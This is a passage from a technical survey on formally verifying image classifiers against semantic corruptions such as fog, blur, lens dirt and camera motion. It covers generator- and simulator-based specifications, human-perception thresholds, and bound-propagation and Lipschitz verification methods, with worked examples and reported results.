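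| Corruption | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

A radius of 0.2 for fog is not comparable to 0.2 for blur because, as Wu and colleagues note, the generator rescales $\delta$ for each picture, and different generators do so differently. The results therefore don't show that the classifier handles blur better than fog. The radii are also small. A code that is a single number from a standard normal distribution falls within 0.5 of the centre only about 38% of the time, and longer codes do so less often, so even the right-hand column covers only the most typical corruptions in each learned set.

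With the same method, Wu and colleagues found that two classifiers with similar average accuracy differed in how many images could be certified. On handwritten digits with a learned shear, which slants the digit, two training methods gave almost the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%. At $\delta = 0.1$, 37.0% of images could be certified for one classifier and 73.8% for the other. A classifier trained on the generator's own samples did best, with 86.6%.

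Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and that the conditions for Wong and Kolter's theorems may not hold in practice. They want people to inspect both the learned changes and the counterexamples. If verification fails, someone can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But if the generator has never learned heavy snow, verification may succeed and leave no counterexample to inspect. The remedy is more paired data, though they note that photographing the same street in different conditions is expensive.

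Verifiers now have established tests that combine a generator with another network. In the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, one benchmark joins a generator of road scenes to a second network that evaluates the generated images. The generator's inputs are the distance to the vehicle ahead and a short noise vector. The query has five effective inputs, compared with 3,072 for the CIFAR-based image benchmarks, although the networks have up to 68 million parameters.

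Yuan and colleagues took a different route in their system, GCERT. They start from a generator that produces whole pictures from codes and look for a direction $s$ in the space of codes that corresponds to one kind of change, such as rain or a dog standing up. The changed pictures are then

$$x' = g(z + t\,s), \qquad 0 \le t \le t_{\max}$$

where $z$ is the code of the original picture. The set has one setting, $t$, just like a formula. It is only useful if the direction changes nothing else and does so smoothly. Ordinary generators fail on both counts. Yuan and colleagues warn, for example, that the path between a picture and its copy rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. They therefore separate the directions mathematically and retrain the generator to remove sudden jumps. Because the codes then form a straight line segment, a verifier can follow it exactly through many common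 kinds of network.

GCERT cannot certify robustness to a change that was missing from its generator's training data, and Yuan and colleagues place such changes outside its scope. They suggest retraining the generator when a new concern arises, but this only helps with changes that someone has already thought of. The generator also produces the original image, so if it reproduces a photograph imperfectly, the proof applies to the imperfect copy.

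### Simulators

A simulator renders pictures from a description of a scene, and carmakers already use simulators for training and testing. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed to include the simulator in the property to be proved. If $s$ is a configuration, with the road, the weather and the position of each pedestrian, and $\text{sim}(s)$ is the resulting picture, the requirement takes the form

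$$\text{for all } s:\quad \Psi\big(s,\; f(\text{sim}(s))\big)$$

Unlike the other approaches, this one has no reference picture $x$ and covers every scene that the simulator can render. The right answer is known from the configuration, which records where the pedestrians are, so the output condition can be "detect every pedestrian" instead of "do not change the answer".

Girard-Satabin and colleagues require a simulator to produce realistic pictures and to include the full variety of situations that the system has to handle. Neither requirement has a formal definition, so the proof rests on a judgement about the simulator. The proof also requires the simulator in a form that a logic solver can process, and a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of variables. The 2019 paper left that problem for later work. Its only example, for which it gave no results, used tiny black-and-white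 pictures with single white pixels as obstacles, which a solver can describe directly.

### A dirty lens

Dirt on the lens is common in outdoor cameras, and it is awkward to describe with any of these methods. Suppose a spot of mud covers 5% of a 32 by 32 picture, or about 51 pixels, and turns white pixels black. The L∞ size of the change is 1, so any L∞ ball large enough to include it also includes every possible image. The L2 size is about 12.4, more than twice that of the brightness shift. A norm ball also cannot express that the pixels in a spot are next to each other.

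A formula can. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses this case as an example: material on the lens blurs regions of the image, so engineers can find out how much blur the network tolerates and relate it to measures that mean something in the application. One way to write a blurred spot is

$$c(x, \theta) = (1 - m)\,x + m\,B_\sigma(x)$$

where $B_\sigma(x)$ is the blurred picture and the mask $m$ is 1 inside a circle and 0 outside. There are four settings: two for the centre of the circle, one for its radius and one for the blur. Ten spots need forty. Real dirt has ragged edges, water drops bend the light, and a film of dust that is nearly invisible on a cloudy day can turn half the picture white when the sun is low. Each of these needs its own formula, and somebody has to think of it first.

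For a learned set, a team could photograph the same scenes through a clean lens and a dirty one. The generator would learn the dirt's ragged edges without anyone describing them, but only for the kinds of dirt in the photographs. An average over all pixels is a poor check on small spots, because a speck that covers 0.5% of the picture adds at most 0.005 to the mean squared error, even if it turns white pixels black. A generator could therefore omit specks and still score well. In GCERT, a single direction might make one pattern of dirt thicker, but it cannot represent a spot that can appear anywhere.

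A simulator could put dirt on a virtual lens and a low sun in front of it, producing glare that neither would cause alone. It would have to model how light scatters in the dirt, and a verifier would have to reason about that model as well as the network. Such combinations matter. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which a partly automated car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and they point out that a human test designer would have struggled to think of that case.

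## Whether the right answer stays the same across the set

A robustness specification assumes that the original label is still right for every picture in the perturbation set. This assumption fails when a corruption destroys the evidence for the label or replaces it with evidence for another one. For example, the simple fog formula turns every picture into the same white rectangle at density 1. If the range extends that far, the perturbation sets of a cat and a lorry both contain that rectangle. No network can meet both requirements, because it would have to label the rectangle a cat for one and a lorry for the other.

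Stopping at a density of 0.99 removes the shared member but hardly helps, because the whole picture then fits into four of the 256 brightness levels an ordinary image file can store, and a person sees only white.

If the set is too large, the specification requires the network to give wrong answers or make lucky guesses. A set can also be too small and leave out changes that people handle easily, so a network can meet the requirement and still fail in mist. The common L∞ ball for CIFAR-10 has both faults, since it excludes a brightness shift of 0.1 but includes pictures that people assign to a different class.

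Overlap between sets also limits what training can achieve. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach, and it is above zero when some inputs fit more than one class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) extends this idea to perturbation sets. Letting each input move within its set makes the classes overlap, which puts an upper bound on certified accuracy.

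### A valid proof of the wrong requirement

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that robustness to a norm ball can make a classifier worse. A classifier is too *sensitive* if its prediction changes when the right answer does not, and too *invariant* if its prediction stays the same when the right answer changes. Ordinary adversarial perturbations exploit excessive sensitivity, and most defences aim to reduce it.

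For a picture $x$ with label $y$, let $\mathcal{O}$ be the true labelling, which in practice means what people say the picture shows. The smallest change that gives the picture a different right answer has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\, \lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\}$$

where $\bot$ stands for "no recognisable class". If the radius of the ball is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains a picture with a different right answer, and a network that meets the specification gets that picture wrong. If the radius is smaller, the ball may leave out larger changes that are harmless, and the network is free to fail on those. No radius avoids both problems when some harmless change is larger than some change of class.

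A set defined by pixel distance can easily include images with different right answers. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

A better distance measure would solve the problem if it always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

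They tested the argument on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with white strokes on black. In an L∞ ball of radius 0.4, a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 and the background can brighten from 0 to 0.4, enough to draw a faint new stroke. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a different digit that closely matched the original after small shifts and rotations, then used it to alter the original within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

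| Allowed change | Made by | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L∞, radius 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞, radius 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L∞, radius 0.4 | hand | 88% |
| Any change to a few pixels (median 25) | program | 55% |

A network from 2019 had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction says 60%.) On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. The proof behind the 87% correctly showed that the network would keep its answer throughout the ball, and the network did so even after the digit had turned into another one.

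The digits were made by hand to be worst cases, so 12% does not estimate accuracy in ordinary use. But a certificate is a claim about the worst cases within a radius, and these digits lie within that radius.

The ordinary test set could not reveal the fault. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so images halfway between a 3 and a 5 are rare. A network can rely on features that predict the label in MNIST and persist when the image changes a lot, but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8.

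On the program's successful alterations at radius 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed for robustness, agreed 8% of the time. Training against larger radii reduced agreement. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training increased it, but networks trained against large radii still agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

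### The same fault in photographs

The right answer can also change at the standard radius for CIFAR-10, which is about a thirteenth of 0.4. The problem is therefore not limited to radii that a defender of norm balls could reject as too large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under a standard set of attacks at this radius. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They judged that 727 of these images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those 727, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

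If people labeled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. A network could score 100% only by giving hundreds of pictures labels that no longer match what they show. Leaving out the 727 images raises the tested network's score to 79.49%. All three raters belonged to the research team, so the exact count is uncertain, but even a much smaller count would mean that the standard ball is too large for some images.

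Larger photographs have the same problem. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an adversarially trained network to design changes with an L2 size of at most 30, or a typical change of about 0.08 for each of the image's 150,528 values. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal, and about 90% of their answers differed from the original category. People hardly noticed changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network. Earlier tests with random noise or ordinary attacks had therefore underestimated how much changes within this L2 ball can alter the category people see.

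Photographs are poorly suited to testing whether robustness must make a network less sensitive to changes that alter the right answer, because people have to judge every label. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) used a problem where the right answer is provable. Their networks had to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. Attaching another graph by one link never changes which of the original links belong to the tree, but attaching it by two links can.

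Training a network to ignore single-link attachments cut its wrongly changed answers from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%. It also cut the network's response to two-link attachments that did change the correct answer, from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Accuracy on unaltered graphs and the response to a change in the cost of an existing link barely moved, so an evaluation with only those two checks would have missed the loss. But when Dong and Qin ran a conventionally trained network separately on each self-contained block of the graph, the wrong changes disappeared and the sensitivity remained, so the task itself did not force the trade-off. Nobody has a comparable rule for separating the parts of an image that matter from the parts that don't.

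### Letting human performance set the range

Fog, frost and blur rarely turn one object into another. They mostly remove evidence of what the object is, so the practical question is how severe a corruption the set should include. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the system's either.

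To apply the rule, they needed a measure of how much a picture has changed to the eye. The settings of a corruption are a poor guide, because brightening a dark picture can make an object easier to see and brightening a pale one can hide it. Hu and colleagues used *visual information fidelity* (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the changed picture. Their measure of visual change is

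$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture} \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where a second quality measure determines whether a change is invisible. For a threshold $t$, the perturbation set is then

$$S(x) = \{\, c(x,\theta) : \Delta_v(x, c(x,\theta)) \le t \,\}$$

The same threshold allows different settings for different pictures. VIF suits noise, blur and changes of brightness or colour, but not rotation or other geometric changes.

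Hu and colleagues defined two kinds of requirement over this range. *Correctness-preservation* requires the network to be at least as accurate on changed pictures as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation* requires it to keep its original predictions as often as it does for the least changed pictures. In their example, ResNet-50 preserved correctness because it classified one of three original pictures correctly and two of six brightened or darkened versions, an accuracy of one third both times. It did not preserve its predictions, because it kept its original prediction on all three of the least changed pictures but on only five of the six versions.

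Both requirements compare averages. A network can satisfy correctness-preservation while failing on pictures that are easy for people, provided that it gains elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues derived the thresholds from the answers of about 2,000 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and said whether it showed a car. For each of eight corruptions, the study used 1,000 pairs of original and changed ImageNet pictures and collected five answers per picture, 80,000 in all. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the amount of visual change, smoothed the results and found the point where human performance fell by a statistically significant amount.

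| Corruption | Threshold for correctness | Threshold for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| RGB (colour values) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

(For brightness, the paper's main text gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.) The thresholds barely changed when Hu and colleagues recomputed them from random subsets of the images, but they don't carry over to other kinds of image. On the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, the correctness threshold was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression.

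By these thresholds, ImageNet-C's brightness range is wider than what people tolerate, while its ranges for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost are narrower.

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 pretrained networks on random samples from the ranges. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, but for ImageNet the shortfalls were tiny. ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass with that much sampling error, a network would have to be about one point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. ResNet-50 was right on 99.5% of the clean ones, so it would have failed even with a perfect score on the noisy ones.

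The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. The worst network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated. The network with the highest benchmark accuracy under JPEG compression ranked fifth of seven on correctness-preservation.

### Whether people are the right standard

When a threshold is based on average performance, some pictures below it will be unrecognisable and some above it will be perfectly clear. The threshold also depends on the size of the study, since with more participants, a study could detect a smaller drop in accuracy. It depends on the question too, since "car or not" is easy to answer from a vague outline.

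Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose among 16 classes. In 58 of 65 combinations of distortion and severity, human accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on undistorted pictures, and in 11 it was not significantly better than chance. Xu and colleagues use human accuracy itself as the severity scale. They convert each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and compute

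$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

where $\bar{l}$ is the mean of the converted accuracies and $s$ their standard deviation. If the means correspond to accuracies of 95% and 80%, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is about −3.1. This puts blur and noise on one scale without using an old network such as AlexNet as the reference.

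They also found that people tended to fail on the same pictures under mild distortion, but that errors depended more on who was looking as the distortion grew. Averages therefore describe mild distortions better than strong ones. With only four participants per condition, the scale is rough, but the pattern suggests caution near the upper end of a range.

An engineer can avoid relying on averages by asking people about individual members of the set. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) had human assessors judge whether artificial test inputs were valid and kept their original labels. This is expensive, and people can judge only a sample of a continuous set. However, some human data can be reused for similar corruptions. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*,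 tested 14 corruptions on 7,718 people and found that four kinds of noise affected them almost identically, as did five kinds of blur.

People also make mistakes, but Hu and colleagues took the correct labels from the data set and used the participants only to determine how far the range extended. A short viewing time probably makes the range too narrow rather than too wide. In *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), 30 volunteers recognised about 89% of a set of challenging video clips, even with both sound and picture corrupted at the highest severity.

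A more recent objection is that networks can now recognize things that people cannot. In Shen and colleagues' study, no network matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change, but the best three were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise once visual change exceeded 0.85. A year later, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 people in a laboratory with a large collection of vision models on six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and pasted-on stickers. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of them, and beat that person by a wide margin on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. People were still more accurate on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilt the picture from vertical lines.

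Li and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on the distortions to test how much information about the class they left. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so a picture that people can't recognise may still contain enough information to identify its class. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) reports that two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed a similar ability when they found a target among other letters even after blurring had reduced each letter to a smear a few pixels wide.

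These results don't refute the rule, which only requires a system to cope with what people can see and permits it to do better. They do show that an image can still contain evidence of the right answer when people fail to recognise it, so a human threshold cannot serve as the upper limit of every requirement. But the remaining evidence may be of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels, among other cues. A network that recognises a boat by the water around it may do well under heavy distortion and then fail on a boat on a trailer.

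For severities beyond the human range, the relaxed condition of Afzal and colleagues is a reasonable compromise, since it lets the network change its answer as long as its confidence in the new one is low. Failures within the human range are harder to excuse, and current models still fail there. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of models that take both pictures and text, and found that how severe a corruption looked only weakly predicted how much harm it did. Glass blur at its lowest severity lowered accuracy on a test of visual understanding by about 8 percentage points on average, and some resampling and geometric distortions lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

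## Proofs that cover every corruption in the set

Once engineers have settled on a perturbation set, a proof has to cover every picture in it. The usual method treats the corruption as extra layers in front of the network. The combined function takes the settings $\theta$ as its input, and the picture $x$ becomes a constant inside it:

$$g(\theta) = m(c(x,\theta))$$

Here $m$ is the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the classification is correct, so the specification holds if $g(\theta) > 0$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$. If each setting has its own range, $\Theta$ is a box with one side per setting, such as an interval for brightness or a rectangle for brightness and contrast. The verifier computes a lower bound on $g$ over the box. If that bound is positive, it is a certificate that the specification holds.

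### An example with two pixels

Take a picture with two pixels, $x = (0.6,\ 0.2)$, and a network with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad m = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.2$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For the original picture, $h_1 = 0.4$, $h_2 = 0.3$ and $m = 0.3$, so the network is right.

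Suppose the specification covers brightness shifts $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The changed picture is $(0.6 + b,\ 0.2 + b)$. The difference between the pixels stays at 0.4, so $h_1$ does not change. The input to the second ReLU is $0.3 + 2b$, which stays positive over the whole range. The margin is therefore

$$g(b) = 0.8 - (0.3 + 2b) - 0.2 = 0.3 - 2b$$

and lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This proves the specification for all brightness shifts in the range, and the result is exact.

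The L∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets $x_1$ vary between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ vary independently between 0.1 and 0.3. The simplest way to bound the margin is *interval arithmetic*, which computes a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in turn. It puts $h_1$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and $h_2$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is then $2 \times 0.2 - 0.5 - 0.2 = -0.3$.

No picture in the ball has a margin that low, because $h_1 = 0.2$ requires $x_1 = 0.5$, while $h_2 = 0.5$ requires $x_1 = 0.7$. Both ReLU inputs are positive throughout the ball, so the margin is exactly $x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.3$. Its true minimum is −0.1, at the picture $(0.5,\ 0.3)$, so the network is not robust over this ball, although interval arithmetic overstates how far the margin falls below zero.

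Halving the original's contrast around its mean of 0.4 also produces the picture $(0.5,\ 0.3)$. A network with a valid proof of robustness to brightness therefore fails under a contrast change that the specification left out.

Milder contrast changes are harmless, because the margin with contrast factor $a$ is $0.8a - 0.5$, which is positive for any $a$ above 0.625. The network thus meets a contrast specification for factors from 0.7 to 1 as well as the brightness specification. It still fails when both changes happen together at $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$, where the picture is $(0.64,\ 0.36)$ and the margin is −0.14. Separate proofs for two corruptions do not cover their combination, which needs a proof over a two-dimensional box of values for $a$ and $b$.

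### Linear bound propagation

Putting the brightness formula in front of the network does not tighten the bound if the verifier then uses interval arithmetic, which discards the information that both pixels depend on the same $b$. With $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1, $x_1$ is again between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the bound is still −0.3.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps that information. For every unit in the network, it stores two linear functions of the settings, a lower bound and an upper bound on the unit's value. In the example, it stores $x_1 = 0.6 + b$ and $x_2 = 0.2 + b$. When the first hidden unit subtracts one from the other, $b$ cancels. Both ReLUs have positive inputs, so the method obtains $0.3 - 2b$ and its exact minimum of 0.1.

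It loses precision when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, because the function then has a bend that a single line cannot follow. If the input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the method encloses the ReLU between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

This happens in the example if the L∞ radius grows to 0.2. The input to the second ReLU then ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, and the upper line is $0.875(z + 0.1)$. Linear bound propagation gives a lower bound of −0.55 on the margin, compared with −0.9 from interval arithmetic and a true minimum of −0.5.

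A positive bound is a proof, but the method is *conservative*, so a negative bound may mean either that the network fails or that the lines are too loose. Each layer can add looseness, and so can a corruption that is not linear in its settings, such as rotation or blur, because the verifier has to enclose it between lines too. Semantify-NN, an early tool, did this by expressing such corruptions as network layers. In a comparison in *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), Semantify-NN certified at most 49.37% of CIFAR-10 test images for rotations within ±30°. DeepG, which fits lines to the rotated pixel values, certified 62.5% for rotations within ±10° but only 10.6% within ±30°.

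### Splitting the range

A range that is too wide for a tight bound can be cut into pieces, each with its own bound. *Branch and bound* does this repeatedly. It bounds the margin over the whole range, stops if the bound is positive, and otherwise halves the range and tries again on each half. With this method, even interval arithmetic can prove the brightness specification:

| Range of $b$ | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
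|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.3 | split |
| −0.1 to 0 | 0.1 | done |
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 | split |
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.1 | done |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0 | split |
| 0.05 to 0.075 | 0.1 | done |
| 0.075 to 0.1 | 0.05 | done |

The four finished pieces cover the whole range. They are smallest near $b = 0.1$, where the true margin is smallest, and a verifier spends most of its time in such regions. It also runs the network at individual points to search for a counterexample.

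The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of settings. Cutting the range of one setting into 1,000 pieces is easy, but doing the same for four settings makes a trillion pieces. For a norm ball on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, halving the range of every value would make $2^{3072}$ pieces.

Verifiers therefore often split on the ReLUs instead. They treat negative and positive inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, and in each case the ReLU is a straight line. In the example with radius 0.2, only the second ReLU can have inputs of both signs, and splitting it gives the true minimum of −0.5. Once the verifier has split every such ReLU, each case is a linear problem, so the method is exact for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors. But $n$ such ReLUs can require up to $2^n$ cases, and the verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

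Results from the 2026 verification competition roughly indicate how much splitting adds. Ladner and colleagues describe an intentionally minimal entry, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation without splitting. It proved 544 queries in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, proved 1,982. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds (the α) and carries the sign conditions from each split through the whole network (the β). SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

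### Corruptions emulated by a network

Some corruptions have an exact formula that verifiers can't process. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) got around this in *veriFIRE*, for an industrial airborne system that looks for new fires in infrared video. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second network scores a crop of 25 by 25 pixels from two successive frames, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They verified only this second network, which has about 92,000 parameters.

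From a distance, a young fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over 5 by 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The specification therefore has four settings: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, the blur width $\sigma$ and the fire's intensity $I$. The score must stay at or above $\tau$ for every combination in the box.

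The sensor's manufacturer supplied the blur function, but it is a nonlinear simulation that current verifiers do not support. Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network $B$ to imitate it, using samples from the real function. They then chained three parts together:

$$g(p) = f\big(E(B(p))\big), \qquad p = (x, y, \sigma, I)$$

$B$ turns the four settings into a patch, $E$ inserts the patch into a real background image, and $f$ is the detector. Each background image was one query, and α,β-CROWN ran for up to four hours on each query.

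| Result | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27% | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 11% | 44 seconds |
| No answer within 4 hours | 1,251 | 62% | |

A leading verifier failed on most of the images, even with a small network and only four settings. (The set-up section lists 1,698 blur queries, but the results add up to 2,011.)

A second specification was much easier to verify. It required that the score never fall below its starting value when a fire is made up to twice as intense. This corruption has one setting and is linear, so a single extra layer represents it exactly. The verifier resolved all 2,011 queries within five minutes each, producing 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples. For 44% of the samples, some brighter version of the same fire scores lower than the original. The detector may still catch these fires, because the lower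 score can still be above the alarm threshold. Refaeli and colleagues use the counterexamples to identify which backgrounds cause problems and to collect training data for them.

The blur proofs are exact for the chained network, but they cover the output of the imitation $B$, not that of the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues checked on held-out samples that the difference between the two was smaller than the sensor's noise, but $B$ could be less accurate at settings between those samples. If the error had a known upper limit, the proofs could also cover the manufacturer's function, because the verifier could add a norm ball of that size to the patch. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the imitation network as well.

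*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) puts a learned generator in front of a steering network, much like the generator-based specifications described earlier. Its system, SEVIN, represents each simulated road picture by a code of 8 numbers instead of its 5,120 pixels. SEVIN groups the pictures by the steering they call for, draws a region around each group's codes, and requires the network to steer within the matching range throughout that region. To cover a corruption, it also trains the generator on corrupted pictures.

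With brightness between 60% and 140% of the original, one of two steering networks met all five requirements, and the other failed one. When the range widened to 50% to 150%, the network that had met all five failed two, including the basic requirement to steer to the correct side. Each successful proof took less than two seconds. Verifying two of the requirements directly on the pixels took about ten times as long as verifying them with SEVIN.

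The method is fast because it verifies a much smaller set of pictures. Its proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang also assume that a code halfway between those of two gentle left turns produces a picture of a gentle left turn, but it may not.

### Lipschitz bounds and camera motion

Another way to cover the gaps between samples is to limit how fast a function can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its value never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. If a verifier knows the margin at both ends of an interval $[a, b]$, the margin anywhere between them is at least

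$$\frac{g(a) + g(b)}{2} - \frac{L\,(b - a)}{2}$$

In the two-pixel example, the margin changes by 2 for each unit of brightness, so $L = 2$. Two runs of the network give the margins at the ends of the range, 0.5 and 0.1, and the formula then gives the exact minimum, $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. If the verifier has only the bound $L \le 4$, the formula gives −0.1, and the verifier has to split the range. After two more runs, at $b = 0$ and $b = 0.05$, the lowest bound on any piece of the range is 0.05, which is positive, so the proof is complete.

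The bound is conservative, and it is valid only if $L$ is an upper limit. Estimating $L$ from samples is not enough, because the function may be steepest between them.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verified networks against camera movement by applying this idea to the pixel values instead of the margin. A *homography* maps one view of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, to another. It depends on up to six changes in the camera's pose, three in position and three in angle.

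Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, called yaw. A pixel at horizontal distance $d$ from the centre of the new picture then takes its value from distance $d'$ in the old one, where

$$d' = f \tan\!\big(\psi + \arctan(d/f)\big)$$

and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 100$ and a turn of 5°, the source is 8.7 pixels away at the centre, 16.1 pixels away at $d = -100$ and 19.2 pixels away at $d = 100$. No combination of shifting and stretching by a constant factor has this pattern, so the formulas for flat rotation and scaling cannot describe it.

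As the angle changes, the source position of each pixel moves across the old picture, and the pixel's value follows an irregular curve, perhaps from black to white to grey. The method encloses each curve in four steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a number of sample angles.
2. It fits straight segments below and above the samples.
3. It uses a Lipschitz constant derived from the homography to find how far the true curve could cross those segments between samples.
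4. It moves the segments outwards by that amount, plus a small tolerance.

The shifted segments are guaranteed to enclose the curve. The verifier VENUS then checks the network on all pictures whose pixels lie within their segments.

VENUS answers that question exactly, but the enclosure also contains pictures that no camera movement would produce. The overall method is therefore conservative.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three data sets. These are the shares they could certify for turns of up to 5°:

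| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (turning up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll is an ordinary flat rotation, which training often includes. For the other two movements, robustness fell quickly as the angle increased. On MNIST, 76% of images had a certificate for yaw up to 1°, but no images had one for yaw up to 10°. The traffic-sign experiments, which also included changes in position, had 178 timeouts, so a result of zero does not always mean that the network is known to fail.

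Some failures came from how Durand and colleagues filled the empty strip at the edge of each rotated image. When they replaced the black fill with a reflection of the image, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for yaw up to 2.5° rose from 34% to 42%. The same change made no difference for the traffic signs.

They also verified a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to continue an approach. They certified only 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. Nobody had trained this classifier to be robust, so the figures are a poor guide to what robust training could achieve. The figures do suggest that certifying even a simple yes-or-no classifier for small movements is still difficult.

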